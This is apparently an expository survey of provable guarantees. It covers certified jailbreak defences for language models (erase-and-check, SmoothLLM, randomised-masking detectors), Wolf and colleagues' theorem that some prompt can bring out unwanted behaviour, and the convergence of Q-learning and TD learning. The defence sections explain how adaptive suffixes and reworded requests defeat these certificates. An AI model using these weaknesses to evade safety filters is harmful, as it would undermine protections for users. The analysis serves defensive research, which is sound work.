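Each count includes one run on the full prompt. A 36-token prompt contains $37-j$ blocks of length $j$, for a total of 530 over $j$ from 1 to 20. For scattered tokens, the count is $\sum_{j=0}^{20}\binom{36}{j}$. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the three counts grow roughly like $d$, $nd$ and $n^d$.

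On one data-centre graphics card, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per safe prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds at $d = 2$ to 4.59 seconds at $d = 4$ and 28.11 seconds at $d = 6$. Checking a random 30% of the versions with tokens erased from the end was much faster and still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts, but it has no certificate.

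All three versions assume that the attacker leaves the original request intact. If the attacker rewords it, erasing parts of the prompt no longer recovers a request that the filter is known to catch, so the theorem gives no protection beyond the filter's own ability to recognise the new wording.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

Machine-generated suffixes usually stop working when a few of their characters change, and *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this as a defence. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the language model on every copy. A separate judge labels each response as a jailbreak or not, and the user gets a response from the larger group.

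The guarantee requires the suffix to be "$k$-unstable", which means that the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. Let $p$ be the probability that the random changes alter at least $k$ of them, which follows from a simple count. The defence then succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,p^{t}(1-p)^{N-t}.$$

With $p=0.9$ and ten copies, this is more than 99.9%. But the theorem covers only attacks that have the assumed weakness, and a defender cannot know whether the next attack will have it. Erase-and-check does not assume this weakness.

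Even known attacks violate the assumption that an attack always fails once $k$ of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters in attack suffixes aimed at two models with 7 billion parameters. The attacks' success rate fell steeply but levelled off above zero. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 is $0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$, where $k$ is the number of characters changed, so the fitted success rate never drops below 1.3%. They instead assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters have changed, and they estimate $\varepsilon$ from tests.

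This is more realistic, but the estimate is an average over many suffixes, while the formula needs a limit for the particular suffix used in the attack. Suppose one suffix in twenty survives every change and the rest always fail. That one suffix would defeat the vote every time, however many copies were used, but the average success rate of 5% suggests that a vote over ten copies would stop nearly everything. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

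In the original tests, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of one suffix attack from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Against an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Chen, Wei and colleagues later tested SmoothLLM with a stronger suffix attack built with full knowledge of the defence (*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, 2025). The protected models refused only 62% to 68% of 50 harmful requests.

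The defence also requires $N$ runs of the model per prompt and somewhat reduces accuracy. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Certificates for changed tokens

Chen and colleagues also proved guarantees for a detector, a language model instructed to label prompts as harmful or safe. The guarantees hold for every attack that replaces at most a stated number of tokens.

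In one version, each copy of the prompt has every token masked with probability 10%, and the detector votes on each copy. Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. With probability $0.1^d$ the masks hide all of them, and the altered prompt then looks the same as the original. The proof assumes the worst about all other copies. If a share $p$ of the original's copies get the vote "harmful", the share for the altered prompt is at least

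$$p-(1-0.1^d).$$

Even if $p$ is 1, this leaves 10% for one replaced token, 1% for two and 0.01% for four. A majority vote would therefore certify nothing. Chen and colleagues instead flag a prompt when as few as 0.0046% of its copies look harmful, which allows certificates for up to four tokens. These are the average certified radii, in tokens, for 50 AdvBench prompts:

| Detector | Tokens masked at random | Tokens replaced at random |
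|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Each certificate took a million runs of the detector and holds with 99% confidence. A deployed detector would also need many runs, since a share of 0.0046% is about one copy in 22,000. Such a low threshold also makes false alarms more likely. Chen and colleagues chose it by running the detector on a set of harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius fell to zero.

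In another setting, the attacker cannot change the first ten tokens but may replace tokens in the rest of the prompt and in padding added after it. With more masking, the average radius for Llama 3 rises to 6.57 tokens. Erase-and-check covers longer additions with far less computation, but it does not cover replacements.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the damage that masking does to ordinary answers. They hide random tokens only in the part of the prompt that an attacker can change, and they fine-tune Llama 3 to cope with the gaps. They also derive a certificate for a limited number of changed tokens. In tests, the success rate of one type of attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters.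 These rates were measured against existing attacks and are not certified.

### Why distance fits text badly

A ball of prompts within a few token changes of an original includes requests with a different correct label and leaves out most rewordings of the original request. For example, "Help me forge my boss's signature" becomes harmless if "forge" changes to "read", while "Show me how to sign papers so that they seem to come from my manager" asks for the same thing as the original but shares almost no words with it. Photographs have a milder form of this problem, since most tiny changes to pixels don't change what the picture shows. In text, the smallest possible edit changes a whole token, which may be the most important one in the prompt.

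Chen and colleagues used this to derive a limit on useful certificates. If removing $K$ tokens is enough to remove the harmful meaning, a correct detector can give the same answer under at most $K-1$ arbitrary token changes. By their annotation, the average limit for the 50 prompts is 2.12 tokens, so GPT-4o's radius of 2.02 leaves little room for improvement. A detector with a much larger radius would have to label some harmless prompts harmful, just as the certified digit classifier kept the old label for digits that people read differently.

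Longer prompts raise the limit, but the certified radius rises less. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.60 tokens, while the best certified radius for Llama 3 rose only to 6.84.

One way around the problem is to measure distance inside the model, where prompts with similar meanings tend to produce similar lists of numbers, called activations. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this for three classifiers of toxic text, the largest based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They drew boxes around the final activations of 10,000 harmful prompts and checked whether the last layer would flag every point in each box. The last layer is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so its lowest score in a box is at a corner that a short formula identifies. Every classifier failed the check for at least one of its boxes.

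This is weak evidence that the classifiers miss real prompts. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the classifier flags any point whose coordinates add up to more than 0.5. It flags both prompts, but the smallest box around them includes $(0,0)$, which the classifier does not flag. There may be no prompt with those activations, and Kezins and colleagues could not convert their failing points back into text. The boxes also left out many harmful prompts. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful prompts held back for testing, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of them.

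Smoothing works on models of this size when the distance between inputs is meaningful. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, used language models with 8 billion parameters to classify network traffic from a list of measurements, such as packet sizes. Li added Gaussian noise to the measurements that an attacker can control before converting them into text. The models first needed fine-tuning on noisy data. On two data sets, 55% to 100% of test cases were correct and certified against changes of up to 5% of each measurement's range, with 200 runs of the model per case. The dimension barrier has little effect here. One data set has 14 controllable measurements, so converting an $\ell_2$ radius to an $\ell_\infty$ radius divides it by 3.7, compared with 388 for an ImageNet photograph.

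### A theorem about behaviours that remain possible

There is also a theorem in the opposite direction. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out an unwanted behaviour however rare training has made it. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over text and write it as a mixture,

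$$\mathbb{P}=w\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-w)\,\mathbb{P}_+,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_-$ behaves badly, $\mathbb{P}_+$ behaves well, and $w$ is a small positive weight. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The theorem has two main assumptions:

- After every possible prompt, the average score of $\mathbb{P}_-$ is at most some negative number $g$.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. However many sentences one has already drawn from $\mathbb{P}_-$, the next one favours $\mathbb{P}_-$ over $\mathbb{P}_+$ by more than $D$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two.

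Then for any $\eta>0$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $g+\eta$, and its length in sentences is about

$$\frac{1}{D}\Big(\ln\frac1w+\ln\frac1\eta+\ln 4\Big).$$

This follows from Bayes' rule, since a prompt that is much more probable under $\mathbb{P}_-$ than under $\mathbb{P}_+$ shifts the mixture's weight towards $\mathbb{P}_-$. Each typical sentence from $\mathbb{P}_-$ multiplies the odds of $\mathbb{P}_-$ by about $e^D$ or more. With $D=5$, $\eta=0.01$ and a weight of one in a billion on $\mathbb{P}_-$, the formula gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. Making $\mathbb{P}_-$ a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences, as does generating 1,000 responses and choosing the best-behaved one.

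Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Nobody can extract $\mathbb{P}_-$ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show an unwanted personality trait and used its output as prompts for the original. The original's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and a standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated $D$ to be about five times as high as for the same model before safety training with human feedback. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

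The theorem applies only if part of the model keeps behaving badly after every prompt, including prompts that would normally encourage good behaviour. This is a much stronger assumption than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour, since almost every language model gives almost every sentence some probability. Readers could easily miss the difference because the paper's abstract comes close to stating only the weaker condition. The Llama experiment makes the stronger assumption plausible for a few personality traits but does not establish it for other behaviours, such as giving dangerous instructions.

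Another objection is that the theorem shows only that a prompt exists, and an attacker still has to find it. The experiment weakens this objection, because prompts from an imperfect stand-in for $\mathbb{P}_-$ worked. But fine-tuning that stand-in required access to the model's weights, which users of a closed model do not have. Wolf and colleagues also mention that limiting prompt length could in theory prevent the attack, though a five-sentence limit would rule out many ordinary uses.

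The theorem covers a model with fixed weights that users influence only through the prompt. It does not cover a separate filter that blocks a prompt before the model reads it, or methods that adjust the model's activations while it runs. Wolf and colleagues recommend the activation methods for that reason. The theorem is therefore compatible with erase-and-check. A filter can be guaranteed to catch a known harmful request with 20 tokens added, while the prompt that Wolf's theorem proves to exist may be several sentences long and contain no request that the filter would detect.

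## Q-learning: certain to converge, with no promise about when

Convergence theorems concern training an agent rather than a finished model. The oldest well-known one for an agent that has to learn how to act is about Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 PhD thesis. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the algorithm's estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1.

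### One table entry at a time

The agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\Big]$$

The target, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current table. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target.

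Suppose that, for the machine in the opening section with $\gamma=0.9$, the table currently gives 5 for keeping a good machine, the better action in that state, and 4.2 for the better action with a worn one. The agent keeps a good machine and earns 1. If the machine wears out, the target is $1+0.9\times4.2=4.78$, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the entry moves from 5 to 4.978. If it stays good, the target is $1+0.9\times5=5.5$, and the entry moves to 5.05. Both cases are equally likely, so the average target is 5.14, which is closer than 5 to the correct value of 5.34. The agent never computes this average, because it doesn't know the probabilities.

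Replacing every entry with its average target is an operation on whole tables, the Bellman optimality operator:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_b Q(s',b)$$

The correct table $Q^*$ is the only one that this operator leaves unchanged. The reason is a property that Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call $\gamma$-contraction. For any two tables,

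$$\lVert\mathcal{T}Q_1-\mathcal{T}Q_2\rVert_\infty\;\le\;\gamma\,\lVert Q_1-Q_2\rVert_\infty,$$

where the norm is the largest difference between matching entries.

To prove this, let $D$ be the largest difference between matching entries in the two tables. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel. For each next state, the highest entries in the two tables differ by at most $D$, and so do their averages over the possible next states. Multiplying by $\gamma$ leaves a difference of at most $\gamma D$. If the operator left both tables unchanged, then $D\le\gamma D$, which forces $D=0$.

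### Why the noise averages out

Q-learning uses one random target where the operator uses the average. Call the difference $w$, a random error that is zero on average. The update to the visited entry is then

$$Q\;\leftarrow\;Q+\alpha\,(\mathcal{T}Q-Q)+\alpha w.$$

The middle term pulls the table towards $Q^*$, and the last term shakes it. The pull wins in the long run if the step sizes satisfy two conditions named after Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro:

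$$\sum_t\alpha_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t^2<\infty.$$

If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise that enters after step $n$ has a total variance of at most $\sigma^2\sum_{t>n}\alpha_t^2$. When the sum of squares is finite, this bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The other condition lets the table recover from a bad first guess. The pull reduces the initial error by a factor of roughly $e^{-(1-\gamma)\sum\alpha_t}$, which reaches zero only if the step sizes add up to infinity. Step sizes of the form $t^{-\nu}$ satisfy both conditions when $1/2 < \nu \le 1$.

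Watkins and Dayan proved their theorem differently, with an imaginary card game. Each step of learning becomes a card that records the state, action, reward, next state and step size $\alpha$. To take an action in the game, a player searches down from the top of the deck for a card with the same state and action. The player replays that card with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise discards it and keeps looking. Replaying it gives the recorded reward and leads to the recorded next state, with only the older cards left. At the bottom of the deck, the player receives the initial estimate and the game ends. The best achievable values in this game, with $n$ cards, are exactly Q-learning's estimates after $n$ steps. As the deck grows, the game behaves more and more like the real environment, so its best values approach $Q^*$.

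### The version that a computer checked

Convergence proofs for such algorithms are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, lists published cases:

- Degris and colleagues studied the convergence of another learning method in 2012. Their own erratum indicates that one major result in the peer-reviewed version was entirely wrong.
- Wan and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an earlier peer-reviewed paper had only a pseudo-proof of the result they were proving.
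- The second edition of a standard textbook by Vivek Borkar reports, and repairs, a major gap in the first.

Zhang adds that specialists know of other gaps that nobody has documented. He therefore wrote proofs in Lean for Q-learning and for linear TD, which the next section covers. Lean is the proof-checking language also used to verify the adjustable-noise smoothing theorems. One formula for an expected value, which a human reader would accept at a glance, took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project.

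The Q-learning theorem he checked is as follows. Take an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Let the agent choose its actions by any fixed policy for which the sequence of state-action pairs is irreducible and aperiodic. Let the step size at time $t$ be

$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{(t+2)^{\nu}},\qquad \tfrac23<\nu<1.$$

Then, with probability 1, the table converges to $Q^*$. Irreducible means that the agent has a positive probability of getting from any state-action pair to any other. Aperiodic means that the numbers of steps it can take to return to a pair have no common factor larger than 1, as they would if it could return only after an even number of steps.

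The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof. Successive states in one run depend on each other, so the errors are not independent. Zhang's proof groups the steps into blocks and treats each block as one large step, whose size $\beta$ is the sum of the step sizes in it. The state in which a block begins biases the result by an amount proportional to a single step size $\alpha$, and the proof works only if this bias is at most a constant times $\beta^2$. So $\beta$ must be at least about $\sqrt\alpha$, or $t^{-\nu/2}$, and each block needs about $t^{\nu/2}$ steps to reach that size. The block sizes must also satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, which require the sum of $\beta^2$ over all blocks to be finite. That sum grows like $\int t^{-3\nu/2}\,dt$, which is finite only when $\nu$ exceeds 2/3. A handwritten proof already exists for $\nu=1$.

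The step size in the checked theorem is also closer to ordinary practice than in many older ones. Earlier proofs often used a separate counter for each state-action pair and reduced the step size only when the agent visited that pair. According to Zhang, practitioners rarely do this, and the counter mostly served to simplify the proof.

### What the assumptions exclude

| Assumption | Example that it excludes |
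|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions, with a table entry for each pair | a neural network that estimates the values of similar states together |
| The next state depends only on the present state and action | a machine whose wear depends on its age, when the table does not record age |
| Probabilities and rewards never change | an opponent who adapts to the agent |
| The agent chooses actions by a fixed policy | an agent that increasingly favours the actions it rates highest |
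| Aperiodic | a piece that moves exactly one square per turn on a chequered board |
| Irreducible | any action that the agent cannot undo |

The assumptions of a fixed policy and aperiodicity matter little, because Watkins and Dayan's theorem needs neither. It allows any way of choosing actions, as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that takes a random action 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest value in its table can meet this condition. Zhang expects that extending the Lean proof to policies that change would take major revisions.

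Irreducibility is the most restrictive assumption in practice. Suppose the machine's owner has a third option, to scrap the machine for good. Then no fixed policy satisfies the assumption. If the policy sometimes scraps the machine, it will eventually do so, after which the agent learns nothing more about good or worn machines and the errors in those entries remain. If the policy never scraps it, the agent never learns what scrapping is worth.

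Watkins and Dayan's condition can still be met after a disaster, because their steps need not form one continuous run. Someone can put the agent back in a good state each time, as in a video game or a simulator. The Lean theorem covers a single run, so a reset has to be one of the environment's own transitions. $Q^*$ then includes the rewards that come after the reset, and the best policy may be to crash in order to start again, unless the crash itself carries a large penalty.

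Without resets, a car learning on real roads would have to try every manoeuvre in every situation infinitely often, including steering into oncoming traffic. Watkins and Dayan remark that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions when outcomes are random, since any finite number of trials may have been unlucky. The theorem also does not limit the harm done during learning. It describes only the final table of Q-values, and it holds even if the agent acts at random throughout and earns very little reward.

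### From 100 updates to 10²⁹

A very small example shows how little the theorem implies about time. Take an MDP with one state, one action and a reward of zero at every step, so that the correct value is 0. Let the first estimate be 1 and the discount factor 0.99. Every target is then 0.99 times the current estimate, and each update multiplies the estimate by $1-0.01\alpha_t$. The time needed depends entirely on the step sizes:

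| Step size | Updates to halve the error | Updates to cut it to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | about $7\times10^{29}$ | about $6\times10^{199}$ |
| $(t+2)^{-0.7}$ | about 30,000 | about 14 million |
| constant, 0.1 | about 690 | about 4,600 |
| $1/(1+0.01t)$ | 100 | 9,900 |

With step size $1/t$, the error shrinks like $t^{-0.01}$, so each halving multiplies the elapsed time by $2^{100}$. After a trillion updates, the estimate is still 0.75. At a billion updates per second, the first halving would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe. The error shrinks this slowly because a step size of $1/t$ makes the estimate a plain average of all the targets so far. The early targets, which the agent computed from a bad first guess, therefore count as much as the recent ones.

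The estimate converges to zero in all four rows. Three of the four schedules satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, so an asymptotic theorem based on those conditions gives the same guarantee for the first and last rows.

The constant step size violates the second condition and works here only because there is no noise. If the reward were +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct value would still be 0, but with a constant step size of 0.1 the estimate would fluctuate around zero forever with a standard deviation of about 2.2, more than twice the initial error. Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu, in *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization*, describe a well-known dilemma between constant steps, which leave a persistent bias, and steps that shrink like a power of $t$, which can be prohibitively slow. They study a schedule that decreases linearly to zero at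 a planned final step and has done well in experiments.

The slow rate is not peculiar to a one-state example. In 1997, Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, considered step sizes of 1 divided by the number of visits to the pair. He proved that for large discount factors the error shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

$$t^{-R(1-\gamma)},$$

where $R$ is the frequency of the least visited state-action pair divided by that of the most visited. In the one-state example $R$ is 1, which gives the exponent of 0.01. If some pair comes up a tenth as often as the commonest one, the guaranteed exponent falls to 0.001.

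### How many samples are enough

Finite-time theorems can distinguish between these schedules. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with step size $1/t$ the time needed can grow exponentially with the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and gave a simple example where it does. With step sizes $t^{-\omega}$, for $\omega$ between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only as a power of the horizon. For a horizon of 100, their bound for $1/t$ contains the factor $2^{100}$, which also appears in the one-state example.

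The tightest result for the standard algorithm came from Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*. They assumed a simulator that returns a fresh random next state for every state-action pair in every round, and rewards between 0 and 1. With suitable step sizes, either constant or of the kind in the last row of the table, every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value, with high probability, after about

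$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, and the formula omits a constant and some logarithms. The constant step size is legitimate here because the user chooses it in advance to suit $\varepsilon$, and makes it smaller when more accuracy is needed.

Li and colleagues also proved that the fourth power is unavoidable for Q-learning. Their hard case has only four states, one of which offers two actions with identical consequences. Q-learning overestimates the value of that state because it takes the maximum of two noisy estimates. If both actions are worth 0 and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate is 0.5 on average. Q-learning then uses this overestimate in its next target, so the error spreads.

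Other methods need fewer samples. The simplest one counts how often each action led to each next state, builds an estimated MDP from the counts and solves it. Chi and colleagues explain that this method, with a tiny random change to the rewards, needs about $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, and that no algorithm can improve on this for the hardest MDPs by more than constant and logarithmic factors. At a discount factor of 0.99, Q-learning therefore needs about 100 times as many samples in the worst case as the best methods.

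These are the figures for a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon=1$, which is 1% of the largest possible value. The video game runs on an Atari 2600, a console from 1977 with 128 bytes of working memory and 18 possible joystick actions:

| Environment | State-action pairs | Samples, Q-learning | Samples, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 10 by 10 squares, four moves | 400 | $4\times10^{10}$ | $4\times10^{8}$ |
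| Atari game that uses only 10 bytes of memory | $2\times10^{25}$ | $2\times10^{33}$ | $2\times10^{31}$ |
| Atari game, every pattern of all 128 bytes | $3\times10^{309}$ | $3\times10^{317}$ | $3\times10^{315}$ |

A simulator that produces a million samples per second would take about 11 hours to generate the 40 billion samples for the grid. These sample counts are worst-case figures for MDPs of each size. If moves on the grid are deterministic and the agent knows this, it can learn the whole map from 400 samples, one for each state-action pair. A later section examines whether such bounds predict which tasks are hard in practice.

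A nearly correct table also does not guarantee a good policy. If every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value, the action that looks best can be worse than the true best by up to $2\varepsilon$. An agent that makes such a mistake at every step can lose a total of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this loss is 200, which exceeds the largest possible value of 100, so by this argument 40 billion samples guarantee nothing about the policy. To guarantee a policy within 1 of the best, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.005, which raises the number of samples for the grid to $1.6\times10^{15}$. Chi and colleagues' theorem for the estimated MDP bounds the loss of the policy directly, so the $4\times10^8$ samples in the last column are enough.

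Most agents have no simulator that can start from any state. For an agent that learns from one continuous run under a fixed policy, Li and colleagues replace $|S||A|$ with $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of steps spent on the least visited state-action pair. They also add a term for how long the starting state continues to affect where the agent is likely to be. In a corridor of 20 squares, for example, one action might move the agent forward and the other send it back to the start, with both actions leading back to the start from the last square. An agent that picks between them at random tries each action on the last square about once in two million steps. There are 40 state-action pairs, but the bound is about 50,000 times as large as it would be with a simulator.

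An agent that seeks out pairs it has rarely tried can avoid this penalty. For tasks divided into episodes of $H$ steps, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the best possible rate as about $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, with no factor for rarely visited pairs. But the formula still includes the number of states, so better exploration does not help with the Atari figures.

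According to Royal Holloway, University of London, Google DeepMind presented a program in 2014 that played Atari games at the level of human experts. It used deep Q-learning, which keeps the target from Watkins's update but replaces the table with a neural network. The network can estimate values for screens it has never seen, so the program does not need to visit every state. But the convergence theorems above do not apply to it, because they require a separate table entry for every pair of state and action.

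## When values are approximated, the guarantee can fail

A table stores each value estimate separately, so correcting one doesn't change the others. If a formula with shared weights computes the estimates instead, correcting one also changes others, and the errors can compound until the estimates grow without limit. This can happen even when the formula could represent the correct values exactly.

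The simplest examples use temporal-difference (TD) learning, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy. In its linear form, each state $s$ has a list of numbers $x(s)$, its features, and the estimate is the weighted sum $v_w(s)=x(s)^\top w$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives the reward $r$, the program computes the TD error $\delta$ and adjusts the weights:

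$$\delta = r+\gamma v_w(s')-v_w(s),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\delta\,x(s).$$

The target $r+\gamma v_w(s')$ uses another estimate in place of later rewards, which is called bootstrapping. Data are off-policy if their states and actions occur with different frequencies than they would under the policy being evaluated. Q-learning usually involves both, because its target uses the estimated value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually does. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook calls the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation the "deadly triad".

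### One weight, two states

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied when linear TD converges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. A single weight $w$ sets both value estimates, which are $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. The first state always leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so $w=0$ gives the correct values.

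Suppose the program updates only at the first state. The TD error is $2\gamma w-w$, and each update multiplies $w$ by

$$1+\alpha(2\gamma-1).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this factor is 1.08, so $w$ grows about 2,200-fold in 100 steps. Raising $w$ by 1 raises the estimate by 1 but the target by 1.8, so each update widens the gap between them. Any discount factor above 1/2 also makes $w$ grow without bound, and a smaller step size only slows the growth.

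Updates at the second state would correct this. If that state leads back to itself, each update there multiplies $w$ by 0.96. Alternating between the two states still makes $w$ grow by about 3.7% per pair of updates, but $w$ shrinks if the second state gets two updates for each one at the first. An agent that follows the actual transitions leaves the first state after one step and never returns, so $w$ goes to zero.

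Baird (1995) had already published a larger counterexample in *Residual Algorithms*. The version now in common use has seven states, eight weights and zero rewards. The estimated value of state $i$ is $2w_i+w_8$ for the first six states and $w_7+2w_8$ for the seventh. If every state leads to the seventh and the program updates all seven equally often, then with $\gamma=0.99$ and a step size of 0.01 the estimates eventually grow by about 1.7% per sweep. The eight weights can represent any values for the seven states, so the failure is not due to a lack of flexibility.

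### What linear TD does guarantee

Linear TD avoids this problem when its data are on-policy. The conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, states the theorem for a finite set of states. The theorem assumes that the data come from one endless run under a fixed policy, that the run keeps returning to every state, and that the features are linearly independent. It also assumes that the step sizes never increase and satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. The weights then converge with probability 1. Zhang's Lean proof of this convergence covers a narrower range of step sizes.

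The proof measures errors in a norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\mu$ that weights each state by how often the run visits it. Averaging over next states cannot increase an error in this norm, because the next states have the same long-run frequencies as the current ones. The discount then shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, and replacing the result with the nearest values that the features can represent does not increase it. With other weights, averaging can increase the error. In the two-state example, with all the weight on the first state, an error of $w$ becomes $2\gamma w$ after averaging and discounting.

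The limit need not be the correct values $V$, since the features may be unable to represent them. Let $e$ be the error of the best representable approximation and $D$ the error of TD's limit. The limit and the best approximation differ by at most $\gamma D$, so $D\le e+\gamma D$, which gives Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound:

$$D\;\le\;\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound allows TD's error $D$ to be up to 100 times the smallest possible error $e$. The best approximation is an orthogonal projection, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the sharper inequality $D^2\le e^2+\gamma^2D^2$, which lowers the factor to 7.1. If the features can represent $V$ exactly, $e$ is zero and TD finds $V$.

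The theorem covers only the evaluation of one fixed policy, not its improvement. It requires both on-policy sampling and linear approximation, and the guarantee can fail if either condition is dropped. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that, for any mismatch between the sampling frequencies and the run's long-run frequencies, linear TD diverges for some environment with those long-run frequencies and some set of features. They also constructed a smooth nonlinear formula for which TD diverges even on-policy, though they described it as somewhat contrived and left open whether TD could also diverge with ordinary neural networks.

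### Following a true gradient

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes these divergences to the fact that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any single fixed objective. The TD update moves the estimate towards the target as if the target were fixed, although changing $w$ changes both.

Baird proposed minimising the squared TD error and differentiating the target too. In the two-state example, this multiplies $w$ by $1-\alpha(2\gamma-1)^2=0.936$ per step, so $w$ shrinks to about a thousandth of its initial value after 100 steps. When outcomes are random, however, the average squared error also includes the variance of the target. Minimising this error pushes the values of the possible next states towards each other, even where they should differ. Avoiding this requires two independent samples of the next state, which an agent outside a simulator can rarely get.

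Gradient TD, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2008 and 2009, needs only one sample. Ordinary TD stops moving when the average of $\delta x$ is zero, so gradient TD minimises a measure of how far that average is from zero. One version keeps a second set of weights $h$, which learns to predict the TD error from the features:

$$h\leftarrow h+\beta(\delta-h^\top x)\,x,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(h^\top x)(x-\gamma x').$$

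Here $x'$ is the feature list of the next state and $\beta$ is a second step size. In the two-state example, $h$ settles near $0.8w$, and $w$ then shrinks by the same factor of 0.936. With linear features and suitable step sizes, the method converges on off-policy data too.

Gradient TD's limit can still be poor, because the error bound above assumes on-policy frequencies. If leaving the first state in the two-state example earns 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.51, the true values are 0.01 and 0. Setting $w=0.01$ would give the first value exactly and miss the second by only 0.02. But if all the data come from the first state, the average TD error is $0.01+0.02w$, which is zero at $w=-0.5$, so gradient TD converges to the values −0.5 and −1.

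By 2018, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, researchers had mostly not extended such repairs to nonlinear functions, and few practitioners used them.

### Linear Q-learning in a bounded set

Many researchers believed that Q-learning with linear features could also diverge. In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that its weights stay bounded if the agent chooses its actions in a particular way. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a rate. With step sizes proportional to $1/t$, after some initial period,

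$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_t\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{B_1}{(t+t_0)^{b}}\,\lVert w_0\rVert^2+B_2.$$

The first term, which depends on the initial weights, disappears over time. The constant $B_2$ does not.

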